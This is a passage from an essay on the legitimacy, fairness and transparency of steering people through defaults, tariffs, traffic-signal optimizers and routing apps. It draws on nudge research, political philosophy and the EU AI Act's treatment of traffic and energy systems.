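Over the whole collection, the corrected data fit "no average effect" and "some average effect" about equally well, although the reply's title is easy to misread as ruling out an effect. Maier and colleagues did find strong evidence against an average effect for nudges that only provide information. The evidence was inconclusive for nudges that change the structure of a choice, including defaults. Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022), in *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*, are similarly skeptical of nudges in general but name defaults as an exception, which fits what happened in Sacramento.

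Critics also doubt that the average effect means much. Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) points out that studies with different methods, outcomes and populations can't all have the same effect, so one number is at best the middle of a wide range. In Bayesian Spectacles' *Rejoinder*, Maier and colleagues agree that the nudges are very different and reply that they used the collection Mertens had assembled. That is a fair defense of the reanalysis, but a utility still has little reason to use either 0.43 or 0.04 to predict the effect of its own letter.

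Newer studies focus on household behavior. In *No evidence that nonincentivized behavioral interventions effectively mitigate climate change*, Hardaker, Asanov and colleagues (2026) reanalyzed 144 estimates that Nisa and colleagues had collected from 91 studies that offered no money. After correction, the average effect was zero, with strong evidence against any other value. The estimates for energy use and for comparisons with other people were also close to zero. These findings depend partly on the method, since a different type of correction gave an inconclusive result. In *Behavioral, information and monetary interventions to reduce energy consumption*, Khanna, Danilenko and colleagues (2025) found a small to moderate average effect, but that average includes payments as well as messages.

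It may seem that Hardaker and colleagues have refuted Allcott's 2%, but the two findings are compatible. Suppose homes use an average of 30 kilowatt-hours a day, with a standard deviation of 15. A 2% saving is 0.6 kilowatt-hours, so *d* is 0.6 ÷ 15, or 0.04. In a simple trial with two equal groups, the number of households needed for an 80% chance of detecting an effect is about

31.4 ÷ *d*²,

which for 0.04 is nearly 20,000. For an effect of 0.028, the uncorrected average in the larger studies, Hardaker and colleagues put the requirement at 40,100. Fewer than half of the estimates from even those larger studies had that many. Most research on household nudges could not have detected an effect the size of Opower's, whereas trials with hundreds of thousands of homes could.

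### Small averages, large totals and hidden losses

A grid operator cares about total demand, so a cut too small for anyone to notice can still be valuable. Extending Sacramento's critical-peak default to all 530,000 households would lower demand by about 160 megawatts on the hottest afternoons, at 0.305 kilowatts per home. Inviting them to sign up would lower it by about 70 megawatts. The difference is roughly the output of a small gas plant that might otherwise run for only a few days a year. J-PAL counted 6.2 million American households receiving home energy reports in 2012. If each used 2% less, they would save as much as 124,000 homes consume, though weaker results at later sites suggest that the true figure was lower.

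The same total reduction can come from very different experiences. Imagine five homes on a critical-peak tariff that cut their use by an average of 0.3 kilowatts. One is empty until seven, and its owner has reprogrammed the thermostat, saving 0.6 kilowatts without inconveniencing anyone. In another, a retired couple worried about the price turn off the air conditioning and save 0.9 kilowatts. The other three change nothing, and some of them pay more. Someone judging the program only by its load data would consider the couple its greatest success, even though they are sitting in the heat.

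Average bills can mislead in the same way. Sacramento households enrolled by default in the critical-peak tariff saved an average of about $4.50 a month. The average would be the same if 80 out of 100 households saved $8 and the other 20 paid $9.50 more. Most of the actual differences in Sacramento were small, but about one household in 18 stood to lose more than $50 in total on that tariff if it kept using electricity as before. Low-income customers responded less to the new prices, so they avoided less of the peak charge, though a discount of about 30% on their rates reduced its effect.

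Finding the households that lose out takes more data than estimating an average effect. Knittel and Stolper (2024) used records from 902,581 customers of Eversource, a New England utility, to study how the effects of energy reports differ from home to home. Few cities or consumer groups could assemble a sample like that, so outsiders depend on the utility to look for these households and report what it finds.

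A simpler remedy for bills is the "shadow" bill, which shows customers what they would have paid on the standard tariff. Other utilities in the federal program that funded the Sacramento trial tested these bills. A household that is losing money can see that and leave. The retired couple's bill would show only that they had saved, so the utility would learn about the heat only by asking them.

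## Can steering without individual consent be legitimate?

A household in Sacramento could opt out of the new electricity tariff by phone or form, but nobody at a Pittsburgh crosswalk could opt out of the signal plan. The table compares the six cases on whether people could opt out and on other points that bear on whether anyone had the right to steer them.

| Case | Lever | Operator | Objective | Authorization | Ease of exit | Who bore the cost |
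|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pittsburgh signals | Allocation | City, with university software | Less vehicle delay | City traffic staff | Almost none | Pedestrians, drivers on a few routes |
| Boston start times | Allocation | School district, with university software | Fewer buses, healthier hours | Appointed committee approved the goals | Hard | Families facing very early starts |
| Congestion charges | Price | Public agencies | Less traffic, more revenue | Legislatures, plus a vote in Stockholm | Varies with transit | Drivers who paid or gave up the trip |
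| I-66 tolls | Price | State and a private consortium | Free-flowing lanes, revenue | Appointed board approved a rule | Easier where free lanes run alongside | Rush-hour solo drivers, former free users |
| Google's routing trial | Information | Google | Faster traffic overall | No public approval mentioned | Easy for drivers, impossible for residents | Diverted drivers, people on busier roads |
| Energy programs | Information, defaults | Utilities | Lower use, lower peaks | Regulators or utility boards | Easy, except in Colorado's lockout | Homes with higher bills or hotter rooms |

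People who can't leave a system depend most on whoever approved it, yet the traffic signals had the weakest approval of the public programs. Cities probably face few objections to this because the stakes at any one light are so low.

### Why everyone can't have a veto

A shared system has to run on some plan, and no plan would survive if each user could veto it. John Locke, whose political theory rests on consent, conceded this in his *Second Treatise of Government* (1689). He called the agreement of every individual "next to impossible ever to be had," because some people will be ill or busy and the rest have conflicting interests. If each of the 1,200 drivers an hour at Wardrop's crossing independently had a 99% chance of accepting a new signal plan, the chance that all of them would accept it would be about one in 170,000.

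A veto wouldn't free anyone from steering, either, because nobody consented to the old timing. The philosopher Jørgensen (2023) argues more generally in *Just Governance and the Right to the Algorithmic City* that benches, underpasses and sidewalks must take some definite form, and that no form serves everyone equally well. An optimizer therefore never replaces a neutral arrangement.

The old plan's one advantage is that people have built their lives around it. Boston parents had jobs and childcare that fit the existing school day. That is a good reason to phase in a change and help with its costs, but it doesn't justify letting one family stop it, because other families were stuck with the old schedule's worst times.

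A more serious objection is that even if somebody has to choose the signal plan without everyone's agreement, that doesn't settle who should choose it. A city council, a university laboratory and Google could all use the argument equally well. The argument also applies only to decisions that can't be made separately for different people. A crossing can run just one plan at a time, but Sacramento's utility could run two tariffs side by side, and Google could have asked each driver before adding imaginary minutes to a route. Asking would have been possible in both cases but would have reduced the benefits. The operators therefore need to argue that the benefits were worth more than people's chance to refuse, which is much harder than arguing that they had no alternative.

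### Consent by using the road

Locke thought most people tacitly consent to a government by enjoying what it provides. He wrote that anyone within its territory agrees to obey its laws, even a person "barely travelling freely on the highway." By this reasoning, a driver who enters Manhattan consents to the toll.

For Locke, this obligation lasts only as long as the enjoyment does, and it doesn't make the traveler a member of the society. So a New Jersey commuter would owe the toll while in New York but would get no say in setting it. Locke's account describes the commuter's position accurately but hardly justifies it.

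In *Of the Original Contract*, Hume argued that we can infer consent only where people believe the matter depends on their choice. A poor laborer who knows no foreign language and lives on daily wages has no real choice about leaving the country. Hume compared him to a man carried aboard a ship while asleep, whose staying doesn't show that he consents to the captain's authority, because he could leave only by jumping into the ocean. Someone who can reach work only by car is in a milder version of the same position.

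Hume did allow for some tacit consent. He thought the truest example was a foreigner who settles in a country already knowing its government and laws. This suggests two conditions for tacit consent, that people know the terms and that they can decline them without too much hardship. An I-66 driver meets both if they see a $12 toll, know roughly how much time paying it will save, and have a decent free road alongside. The passive households in Sacramento could leave easily, but many seem never to have considered the terms. Google Maps users could simply close the app, but they didn't know that Google was penalizing certain roads. Pittsburgh's pedestrians met neither condition.

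Defenders of online platforms also make Locke's argument, since nobody has to join one. MacInnes's *Algorithms and the justification of power* reports two replies from the philosopher Seth Lazar: staying off the platforms is no longer a reasonable option for most people, and one person's use affects others who stay away. The second reply is stronger for navigation apps, because many drivers could manage without one, but residents can't control whether the drivers passing their homes use them.

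### What people would have agreed to

Perhaps steering people without their consent is legitimate if they would have consented. John Rawls, in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), asks which principles people would choose if they didn't know their own talents, wealth or place in society. T. M. Scanlon, in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), assumes people know who they are and asks which principles none of them could reasonably reject.

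Rawls meant the test for a society's basic institutions, but Wardrop's crossing shows how it works. A driver who didn't know which road they would be on would have a five in six chance of being on the main one. They would choose the longer signal cycle if they judged by the average outcome, but the shorter one, which saves the minor road ten seconds, if they cared most about the worst outcome. The choice therefore depends on how cautious we assume people are. Rawls expected great caution from people choosing the terms of their whole lives, but that much caution would be strange when only ten seconds are at stake.

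The legal philosopher Dworkin, in *The Original Position*, doubted that people are bound by what they would have chosen, even if everyone agrees on what that is. A hypothetical contract, he wrote, "is no contract at all." If you would have sold a painting for $100 on Monday but discovered on Tuesday that it was valuable, a court couldn't fairly make you sell it for $100 on Wednesday because you would have agreed to on Monday. Boston's families were in much the same position. Many would have accepted later high school start times and cheaper buses in the abstract, but that was no reason to hold them to a 7:15 elementary start once they had seen it.

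Dworkin accepted that appeals to hypothetical agreement can be useful. If poker players discover mid-hand that the deck is a card short, one might say that everyone would have agreed beforehand to throw the hand in. The player is pointing out that throwing it in is obviously fair, and that fairness is the real argument. Dworkin also thought a doctor could reasonably ask whether an unconscious, bleeding patient would want a transfusion. But the doctor has to guess because the patient can't answer, while a school district has thousands of parents it could ask.

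Stark (2000), in *Hypothetical Consent and Justification*, replies that Dworkin's objection overlooks the purpose of most of these theories. They use hypothetical consent to show that principles are justified, and base the duty to obey on something else. Stark concedes that this doesn't make obedience voluntary, just as surgery performed against a person's will isn't voluntary even if the person has every reason to undergo it.

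With that concession, hypothetical consent is a sensible way to check a plan's content. Traffic engineers can ask whether someone on the minor road would have good reason to accept the longer cycle, and change it if not. A yes wouldn't show that the driver had agreed, or that the engineers were the right people to decide.

### Fair play

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart argued in 1955 that people who benefit from others' restraint owe them the same restraint. Everyone gets through a crossing safely because other people stop at red lights, so everyone has a duty to stop. This argument suits traffic better than consent does because it explains why a driver who never consented still shouldn't run the light. Rawls at first based the duty to obey just political principles on this idea of fair play, as Stark notes, but later appealed instead to a natural duty to support just institutions.

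Robert Nozick objected in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that fair play would let people create debts by giving others benefits they didn't ask for. In one of his examples, neighbors set up a public address system and take turns running it for a day. A resident who has enjoyed the music and stories through an open window doesn't seem to owe them a day's work. Defenders of fair play usually reply by limiting the duty to benefits that practically everyone needs and that clearly outweigh the burden.

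Working roads probably qualify. Google's trial looks more like the loudspeakers, since drivers gained a few seconds from a program they hadn't heard of. A driver who found out about it could fairly refuse to take the slower route when their turn came.

The restricted duty also binds only people who benefit overall. Cook and colleagues estimate that most private drivers who pay New York's toll lose more in money than they gain in time. Pedestrians who wait longer at every corner get little from faster cars. For fair play to bind these groups, a city would have to give them something else, such as better transit or a quicker walk signal. Even then, a duty to follow a fair rule doesn't give anyone in particular the right to make it.

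### Votes, experts and weights

Locke argued that the majority should make a society's rules because a society has to move one way, and it should move "whither the greater force carries it." But in his account the majority gets its authority from an earlier, unanimous agreement to form the society, and Hume thought hardly any real government had begun that way.

A better argument for voting is that reasonable people disagree about whether drivers should wait so that pedestrians don't have to, and a vote gives each of them the same say. Lazar (2024) argues in *Governing the Algorithmic City* that people who settle such disputes for everyone without authorization fail to respect the others as equals. Officials with democratic authorization are in a better position even when they make mistakes, because they act on the public's behalf and the public has taken on some of the responsibility.

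*Democratic Obligations and Technological Threats to Legitimacy*, by Rubel, Castro and Pham, describes the philosopher Philip Pettit's test, under which authority is legitimate if people can regard decisions that go against them as "just tough luck." A Stockholm resident who voted no in 2006 could plausibly see the result that way, because they had the same vote as everyone else. A Boston parent who had supported healthier school hours and was then given a 7:15 start probably couldn't.

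Other theories judge authority by its results instead of by people's say in it. In Joseph Raz's version, an authority is legitimate if people are better at doing what they already have reason to do when they follow it than when they rely on their own judgment. This is the best case for leaving traffic signals to engineers. No driver can work out which green light will clear the queues along a whole street, so everyone does better by obeying the lights. But while engineers know how to reach an objective, they have no special knowledge of how many seconds of a driver's time should count for one second of a pedestrian's.

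Elected bodies often leave them to answer that question anyway. Suppose a council approves new signals that will "reduce delay without making anyone wait too long." The engineers give each plan the score

average wait + *w* × longest wait,

and choose the plan with the lowest score. They have two candidates.

| Plan | Average wait | Longest wait | Score if *w* = 0.03 | Score if *w* = 0.06 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
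| A | 20 seconds | 180 seconds | 25.4 | 30.8 |
| B | 24 seconds | 90 seconds | 26.7 | 29.4 |

Setting the weight *w* to 0.03 favors plan A, under which somebody waits three minutes, while setting it to 0.06 favors plan B, under which nobody waits longer than 90 seconds. Both weights are consistent with the council's wording, so although the council authorized the program, whoever set *w* decided who would wait.

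Councils can rightly answer that they couldn't function without delegating details, and nobody wants a vote on every setting in a signal cabinet. But a council could look at plans A and B, with the longest waits under each, and choose between them without understanding *w*. Engineers could then set *w* to match the choice, and come back to the council if a later adjustment would noticeably change who loses.

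### Adding up seconds

A plan approved by the right people can still be unfair. If its objective is an aggregate, small benefits to many people can outweigh serious harm to one. In Scanlon's best-known example, a man called Jones has his arm trapped under equipment in a television station's transmitter room. His hand is mashed and he is getting extremely painful shocks, though his injury won't get worse if the rescuers wait. They can free him only by turning off the transmitter for fifteen minutes, during a World Cup match that has an hour left. Scanlon thinks they should rescue Jones at once, however many people are watching.

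Scanlon's reason is that objections to a principle must come from individuals. Jones can object to an hour of agony, while each viewer can object at most to missing fifteen minutes of soccer, and no one suffers all the viewers' disappointments combined. In *Philosophers and the World Cup*, written during that year's tournament, Bertram (2006) doubts that most people share the intuition. He seems to be joking, but how far the example applies to milder harms is a fair question.

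Suppose a new signal plan cuts the wait for 10,000 drivers from 60 seconds to 54, but raises the wait for 20 people on side streets from one minute to eleven. Here are three ways to judge it.

| What counts | Gain to the 10,000 | Loss to the 20 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total minutes | 1,000 | 200 | Adopt |
| Largest individual change | 6 seconds | 10 minutes | Reject |
| Each wait in minutes, squared | 1,900 | 2,400 | Reject |

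The plan is easily justified if the goal is to minimize total delay. It isn't justified under Scanlon's approach, even if ten million drivers would save six seconds each. That seems right for electric shocks, but the approach would be unworkable as a general rule for traffic. Suppose one driver on a side street will wait a minute unless the signal delays 40 others by five seconds each. The lone driver has the larger complaint, so the signal would have to stop the 40 every time.

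Parfit's *Improving Scanlon's Contractualism* argues that Scanlon misdiagnoses what goes wrong when people add up small benefits. In one case, Jack and a million other people will all die at 30. Doctors can either give Jack alone another 40 years or give everyone, including Jack, another five. Comparing individual complaints favors Jack, since 40 years is far more than five. Parfit thinks this conclusion is clearly false, because the others are just as badly off as Jack and each of them would gain five years.

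Parfit thinks the mistake is to ignore how benefits and burdens are distributed among people. He doesn't object to counting how many people are affected, but he would give people a stronger claim the worse off they are. On his view, Jones should be rescued because he is suffering and the viewers aren't.

Squaring each wait before adding them up is one simple way to apply Parfit's idea to a traffic signal, and it resembles the rule Hendriks tested. The eleventh minute then counts much more than the first. But the number of drivers still matters. With 13,000 drivers instead of 10,000, the gain would be 2,470 and the plan would pass. If city officials think nobody should wait eleven minutes, no matter how many drivers each save six seconds, they also need to set a fixed maximum wait.

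For ordinary delays, this combination seems better than either Scanlon's rule or a plain total. Waiting at a light is a nuisance, and it is reasonable to trade one person's nuisance against many others', but not when the wait threatens someone's health or job, as it did for the Boston family with the overnight feeding tube.

### Whether the burden moves around

Drivers pass the same lights every day, so even a benefit as small as six seconds adds up. Someone who saves six seconds at each of ten lights, twice a day for 250 days, saves more than eight hours a year. Adding these savings together raises none of Scanlon's worries, because they all go to one person. Losses add up in the same way. If the same 20 people wait an extra ten minutes on each of those 250 days, each of them loses about 42 hours a year.

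If the burden instead moved at random among all 10,020 people at the crossing, each would have one bad day roughly every two years. Over an average year, a person would lose five minutes to bad days and save 25 on the others, so everybody could expect to gain. The total delay is the same as when 20 people do all the waiting, so an optimizer that scores only the total would score the two arrangements equally.

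Philosophers disagree about whether to judge an objection to a policy before anyone knows who will lose (*ex ante*) or afterward (*ex post*). Suikkanen argues in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism* that judging beforehand can lead to objectionable rules, and that judging only afterward gives implausible answers when a policy spreads a small risk over many people. Suikkanen proposes counting both the harm people actually suffer and the risks they had to live with.

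That proposal fits traffic well. Good odds can justify an occasional ten-minute delay, but they can't justify keeping a person with chest pains at a red light, even if everyone was equally likely to face the wait. Dworkin similarly argued that a bet can be in your interest before a race, but not at the same odds after the horse has stumbled.

It also matters whether a burden rotates among people or only among institutions. Boston's unenforced 1990 policy would have moved schools between start times every five years. Five years is most of a child's time in elementary school, so the burden would hardly have rotated among children.

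### Three tests for governing power

Lazar's *Governing the Algorithmic City* is mainly about search engines, social media and chatbots, which shape how people can deal with one another. It defines governing as deciding, implementing and, if necessary, enforcing the norms of an institution or community. A traffic signal program does something similar when it sets who goes first on a street.

Lazar sets three tests. The power must aim at justified ends, it must follow a proper procedure, and the people who hold it must have the authority to do so. Cost-benefit analysis addresses only the ends. Suppose A steers B, C and D well. If nothing obliges A to keep doing it well, the others live with the risk that A will stop. If A alone decides what counts as doing it well, they aren't A's equals and don't govern themselves.

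Lazar accepts that a grave and urgent threat can occasionally override these objections. Of the six cases, Xcel's thermostat lockout comes closest to this exception. An imminent blackout might excuse locking customers out of their thermostats for a few hours, but not writing the lockout into the program permanently without telling them.

The lockout also illustrates what Lazar calls pre-emptive governance, because Xcel made it impossible for customers to set their thermostats to 74 degrees instead of penalizing those who did. Most theories of authority are about what entitles a state to threaten people with penalties. Lazar imagines a virtual city, "Pre-Emptopolis," where software makes every forbidden act impossible. Nobody needs to be threatened there because nobody can disobey, but residents could still ask what gave the designers the right to decide.

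The cases fail different tests. Boston's schedule had respectable aims, and a public committee with the power to set school hours had approved them, but the procedure gave families no chance to see the results first. Google's trial also had a respectable aim, and it worked by its own measurements, but apparently no public body had authorized it. An internal ethics board wouldn't supply that authority. Lazar finds the decisions of Facebook's Oversight Board often reasonable and procedurally impeccable, but concludes that the board lacks authority to govern because the company created it unilaterally. Stockholm's permanent charge comes closest to passing all three tests, at least for residents of the city.

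Even a traffic light can reasonably be held to these tests. Voters can delegate authority to a council, and the council can delegate it to an engineer. A decision that delays people by seconds also needs less formal approval than one that delays them by hours. A council that once approved a maximum wait and a way to complain would have met most of the requirements.

Lazar seems too generous in suggesting that people show at least a minimal endorsement of a power when they could resist it but don't. The Sacramento trial is evidence against this, since most households that stayed on the default tariff apparently hadn't been paying attention.

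Jørgensen, commenting on an earlier version of Lazar's lectures, would begin with the people subject to the power and ask what options they must have. This approach can apply even when no one is in charge. In the two-road example, drivers left to themselves waste one another's time, with no operator whose authority anyone could question. Jørgensen, drawing on the philosopher Iris Marion Young, treats such unplanned patterns as matters of justice if they leave some groups with fewer options or no say.

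Jørgensen also thinks Lazar exaggerates the difference between software and older kinds of rule. Armrests in the middle of a bench stop people from lying down, and nobody has to threaten them. Until 1974, American women didn't have the option of getting credit in their own names. By the same reasoning, a hand-timed signal that gives pedestrians too little time to cross deserves as much suspicion as one timed by software.

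Jørgensen holds that even a properly chosen ruler isn't enough, because people should have an appropriate influence on the rules that govern them. The two approaches work well together because Lazar's tests identify who has to answer for a signal plan, while Jørgensen's starting point suggests a minimum that the plan must guarantee everyone, such as a safe crossing within two minutes. Someone still has to set that minimum, which is much easier for a crosswalk than for a school day.

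### Nudges that serve a total

Default tariffs and energy reports leave people free to refuse, so they seem less like government control than a red light does. But they work partly because people don't get around to refusing. Cass Sunstein, who defends nudging in *The Ethics of Influence* (2016), argues that some influence of this kind is unavoidable. A utility, for example, has to put customers who do nothing on some tariff. In his view, customers lose no freedom if they can easily switch, and a good nudge leaves people better off by their own standards.

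In a 2014 review of Sunstein's work, the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron worried that officials could undermine people's dignity by exploiting their mental shortcuts instead of helping them become better choosers. This would divide the public into those who know what is going on and those whom they manage. Sunstein's answer is that nobody has time to think hard about everything, and a sensible default saves attention for choices that matter more. The Sacramento trial supports Sunstein's answer, because so little money was at stake that few people would find it demeaning not to research the choice themselves.

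A stronger objection, from Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch's *To Nudge or Not to Nudge* (2010), is that giving people reasons leaves them in control of their own deliberation, whereas a nudge that works through inertia or inattention bypasses it. The need for some default doesn't answer this objection, because being influenced by accident differs from being influenced deliberately. In Sacramento, roughly three quarters of the households in the default group were on the new tariff only because they hadn't acted, and the utility was counting on their inaction.

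Sunstein's standard also fits these programs badly. Enrolling workers in a pension by default is supposed to benefit those workers, whereas a time-of-use tariff is supposed to benefit the grid. Most Sacramento households stood to save nothing on the tariff unless they changed their habits. Google's adjustment deliberately slowed the drivers it diverted. A nudge that burdens people for the sake of others is more like a small tax than helpful advice, and it needs the same kind of approval as a tax.

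Andreas Schmidt, in *The Power to Nudge* (2017), starts from the republican idea of freedom, on which people are unfree if they live under a power they can't control, even if its holder treats them kindly. A government that can steer people's choices without their noticing has such a power. But Schmidt argues that a government can nudge people without dominating them if the nudging is transparent and they control it democratically. Private companies nudge people constantly without meeting either condition, so a public program that meets both could leave people freer than they are when companies do all the nudging.

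This gives Sacramento's utility, which has an elected board, a better claim to set defaults than Google has. But the claim is weaker than it sounds, because tariff design rarely decides utility board elections, and customers can't vote against a default they don't know they are on.

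## What the public should be told

To be transparent, a city or company first has to decide what to disclose. If a utility announces only that it has a default tariff, its customers won't learn who pays more because of it. Most of them would learn nothing from a copy of the billing software.

### Five things to disclose

Suppose a city installs an adaptive traffic signal where a busy road meets a side street and a crosswalk. The table lists five things the city could tell residents, with invented figures.

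| What the city discloses | At this crossing | What a resident can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| That the system exists | A label on the signal post names the software, the operator and a contact | Learn that a long wait is somebody's choice, and ask about it |
| What it optimizes | The lowest total delay to everyone the cameras detect | Ask whether the cameras detect people on foot |
| How it weighs groups and goals | A bus counts as ten cars and a pedestrian as one | Argue for different weights |
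| What it did | The average wait fell from 40 seconds to 32 for drivers and rose from 35 to 50 for pedestrians | Compare the result with what the city promised |
| How it works inside | The code, camera settings and logs | Ask an expert why pedestrians wait longer |

None of these can stand in for the others, and the weights can mislead people who see nothing else. Suppose two pedestrians are waiting while 12 cars approach. Stopping the cars would delay each of them by 15 seconds, or 180 seconds in total. Letting the cars through would make each pedestrian wait another 60 seconds, which the software counts as

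120 × *w*,

where *w* is the weight of a pedestrian compared with a car. If *w* is 1, the pedestrians' delay counts as 120 seconds, so the cars go first. The pedestrians go first only if *w* is above 1.5. A city could truthfully announce that its signals treat a pedestrian and a car alike, while people on foot did most of the waiting on every busy road. Measured waits would show this.

Measured wait times don't show whether another timing would have been better. To judge that, residents need to see the alternatives the city rejected. Boston's school district explored thousands of trade-offs with its optimizer, but families saw only the finished schedule.

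Most people will never want to see the code, but it matters when the results look wrong and nobody can explain why. The cause might be, for example, a camera that fails to detect people in dark coats.

### Why operators owe people an explanation

In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls requires that a society's principles of justice be public, so that everyone knows them and knows that others accept them. In *Nudge* (2008), Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein adapt this condition to nudges, arguing that a government should not choose a policy it could not or would not defend openly to its citizens. They reason that the prospect of embarrassment restrains officials, and that a government that relies on secrecy treats people as tools.

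This version of the condition is fairly weak, because it requires only that officials could defend a policy, not that they have told anyone about it. Google's routing trial arguably passes, since its researchers published an account of it and seem happy to defend it. But drivers could not tell from the app that the trial had added imaginary minutes to some roads.

In *The Ethics of Nudge* (2009), the philosopher Luc Bovens thinks a government should not only announce that it uses a certain type of nudge but also make each instance possible for a watchful person to spot. A customer can spot a default tariff by reading the bill, but a route with a hidden penalty looks like any other route, and a red light looks the same whether the software counts pedestrians or ignores them. The operator has to disclose these facts, because nobody can discover them by paying attention.

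Seth Lazar bases the duty to explain on legitimacy. MINT Research's *Legitimacy, Authority, Democracy, Explanation, in Oxford Studies in Political Philosophy* summarizes his claim that knowledge about governing power must be widely available and that people must be able to challenge that power if necessary. Opaque software may make this impossible. In the paper, Lazar argues that reasonably competent members of a political community must be able to determine whether the powerful are using their power legitimately and with proper authority, so the powerful must be able to explain their decisions, including the software behind them.

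On this view the city owes an explanation to the whole community, including residents who never use the crossing. That suits shared systems, because people who lose a little at each of a hundred corners may never notice a pattern that a neighbor or reporter could find. The standard is also achievable, because a local cycling group doesn't have to understand dynamic programming to judge whether the council approved the objective and whether pedestrians now wait longer.

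Cities should explain hand-timed signals as well as optimized ones. They rarely did so in the past, since the timing plans sat in roadside cabinets and few people asked to see them. Explaining the signals matters more with an optimizer because it can change the waits at every corner without anyone visiting a cabinet.

### Reasons for secrecy

People can exploit a rule once they know it. If a signal gives priority to groups of cyclists and detects them through a phone app, a driver in a hurry has a reason to fake a group of cyclists. In 2020 the security researchers Rik van Duijn and Wesley Neelen showed that they could make smart signals in several Dutch cities detect cyclists who weren't there. But they found the weakness by taking apart the apps, so keeping the priority policy secret would not have stopped them.

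Most of what a city would publish is hard to exploit. Drivers can't use last month's waiting times, or the fact that a bus counts as ten cars, to cheat the system. Commuters who learn that a toll rises at seven may leave earlier, but the toll is meant to encourage that. The risk of gaming is a much better reason for secrecy in fraud detection than in traffic control.

A supplier can reasonably keep its forecasting method a trade secret, but the weights a city gives to buses and pedestrians are public policy. The city can also measure waits without seeing any code. Vancouver, for instance, could publish how long people wait at each corner it retimes on advice from Google's closed software. Secrecy does more harm when the measurements reveal a problem that only the supplier can investigate. A city has the most leverage before it signs the contract, when it can insist that an independent expert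 be allowed to inspect the system.

Security is a good reason to withhold some details, such as network layouts and known faults, but not to hide what a system optimizes for. Knowing that a traffic signal minimizes total delay wouldn't help anyone break into it.

A short table of the average and longest waits at each corner would be far more useful to residents than a full list of signal settings. The province of North Brabant reports in the Dutch Algorithm Register's *intelligent traffic control installation (iVRI)* that each intersection has hundreds of parameters that engineers can adjust. With 300 parameters at each of 100 intersections, a province would have to publish 30,000 numbers, and a resident couldn't work out from them how long anyone waits. The table would cost more because someone has to count the pedestrians, but a city could start with a sample of intersections and the corners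 that people complain about.

### Whether a nudge survives disclosure

Several experiments suggest that defaults can work even when people notice them. In *Warning: You Are About to Be Nudged* (2015), George Loewenstein, Cindy Bryce and colleagues asked people to fill in a hypothetical advance directive, a document stating which medical treatments they would want if they became too ill to decide. The form had a preselected answer, which favored either comfort or prolonging life. The researchers told some participants about the default before they chose, and told others afterward and let them revise their answers. The default still influenced choices in both groups.

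*Can Nudges Be Transparent and Yet Effective?* (2018), by Hendrik Bruns and colleagues, reports a laboratory experiment in which participants could contribute real money to cutting carbon emissions. One group saw no default and another saw a preset contribution. Three more groups saw the same preset contribution along with a statement that it might influence them, an explanation of its purpose, or both. The default raised contributions, and none of the disclosures significantly changed its effect.

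Disclosure could easily have removed a modest part of the effect without the study detecting it. Each group had roughly 100 people. By the formula used earlier for energy trials, comparing two groups of that size gives an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the difference is at least about 0.4 standard deviations.

Floor Kroese, David Marchiori and Denise de Ridder tested the effect of disclosing a nudge at Dutch train stations in *Nudging Healthy Food Choices* (2016). One snack shop moved healthy food to the cash register, a second did the same and put up a sign explaining why, and a third changed nothing. After adjusting for sales in an earlier week, both shops that moved the food sold more healthy products, with no difference between them. This is modest evidence, because each condition had only one shop and one week of results, but the study measured actual purchases. A later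 research review also concluded that nudges don't depend on people being unaware of them. People's preferences mattered more, since it is hard to nudge people into something they don't want.

Sacramento's default tariff fits this pattern, since most households stayed on it even though the utility had written to them beforehand. But many of them probably never read the letter, and an unread disclosure can't weaken a nudge or do much to inform people.

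These findings don't carry over to Google's routing trial, because telling a driver that the suggested route is a minute slower gives them a new reason to reject it, unlike telling people that an answer is preselected. But if a scheme works only as long as people lack a fact that would change their decision, losing the scheme's benefit is a poor excuse for hiding that fact.

### Which systems the EU's AI Act covers

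The European Union's AI Act imposes extra duties on AI systems it classifies as high-risk. Annex III of the Act, reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu, lists high-risk uses. Point 2 covers AI used as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity.

Whether this includes traffic optimizers depends on the meaning of "safety component." The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026), from May, exclude systems that only improve efficiency or cost and don't directly protect people or property. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, wrote a similar exclusion into the Act. But the regulation also counts any system whose failure would endanger health and safety as a safety component.

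The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page lists AI that monitors traffic and adjusts the lights as an example of a high-risk system. It also lists a controller that gives some road users priority, because a malfunction could cause gridlock, delay ambulances or make accidents more likely. The page does not count software that only analyzes traffic flow as high-risk.

A fault in the optimizer could cause harm even if a separate safety device prevents conflicting green lights. The device would prevent many collisions, but it wouldn't free an ambulance from a traffic jam.

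The draft guidelines add another condition. According to the law firm McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, a system counts under point 2 only if a government has designated its operator as a "critical entity" under a separate EU directive. The same software could therefore be high-risk in one city but not in another. Operators don't have to reveal their designation even to the companies that supply their AI, so residents might be unable to find out whether the rules apply to their traffic lights.

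The six American cases are outside EU law, but the table shows how the Act would probably classify similar systems in Europe.

| System in Europe similar to | High-risk? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Pittsburgh's signals | Probably, if the operator is a critical entity | The software changes the lights itself |
| Google's Green Light | Probably not | Engineers decide whether to change the lights |
| Express-lane tolls | Probably not | The software manages demand and has no direct safety function |
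| Google Maps routing | Probably not | The app gives advice and doesn't operate the road |
| Energy reports and default tariffs | Probably not | They influence demand but don't protect the grid directly |

Even the first row isn't certain, because Surtrac schedules traffic with a conventional optimization method, which someone could argue isn't AI. The July amendments count against that argument, since their list of AI technologies includes systems "based on search and optimisation."

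A safety law can reasonably focus on systems that could hurt people, but that focus probably means it covers a traffic signal that a city controls and leaves out a company that reroutes traffic across ten cities.

### What the Act would tell residents

The Act gives the public little information about the traffic systems it does cover. Three of its main disclosure rules exclude everything under point 2.

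*Article 86*, in the European Commission's online edition of the amended Act, gives people the right to a clear explanation of the AI's role in a decision that has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way, if they think it harmed their health, safety or rights. The article exempts point 2 systems. Removing the exemption would make little difference at a crosswalk, because a single red light would rarely be significant enough to qualify. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research program, points out that the right also applies only where people don't already have one under the EU's data protection law.

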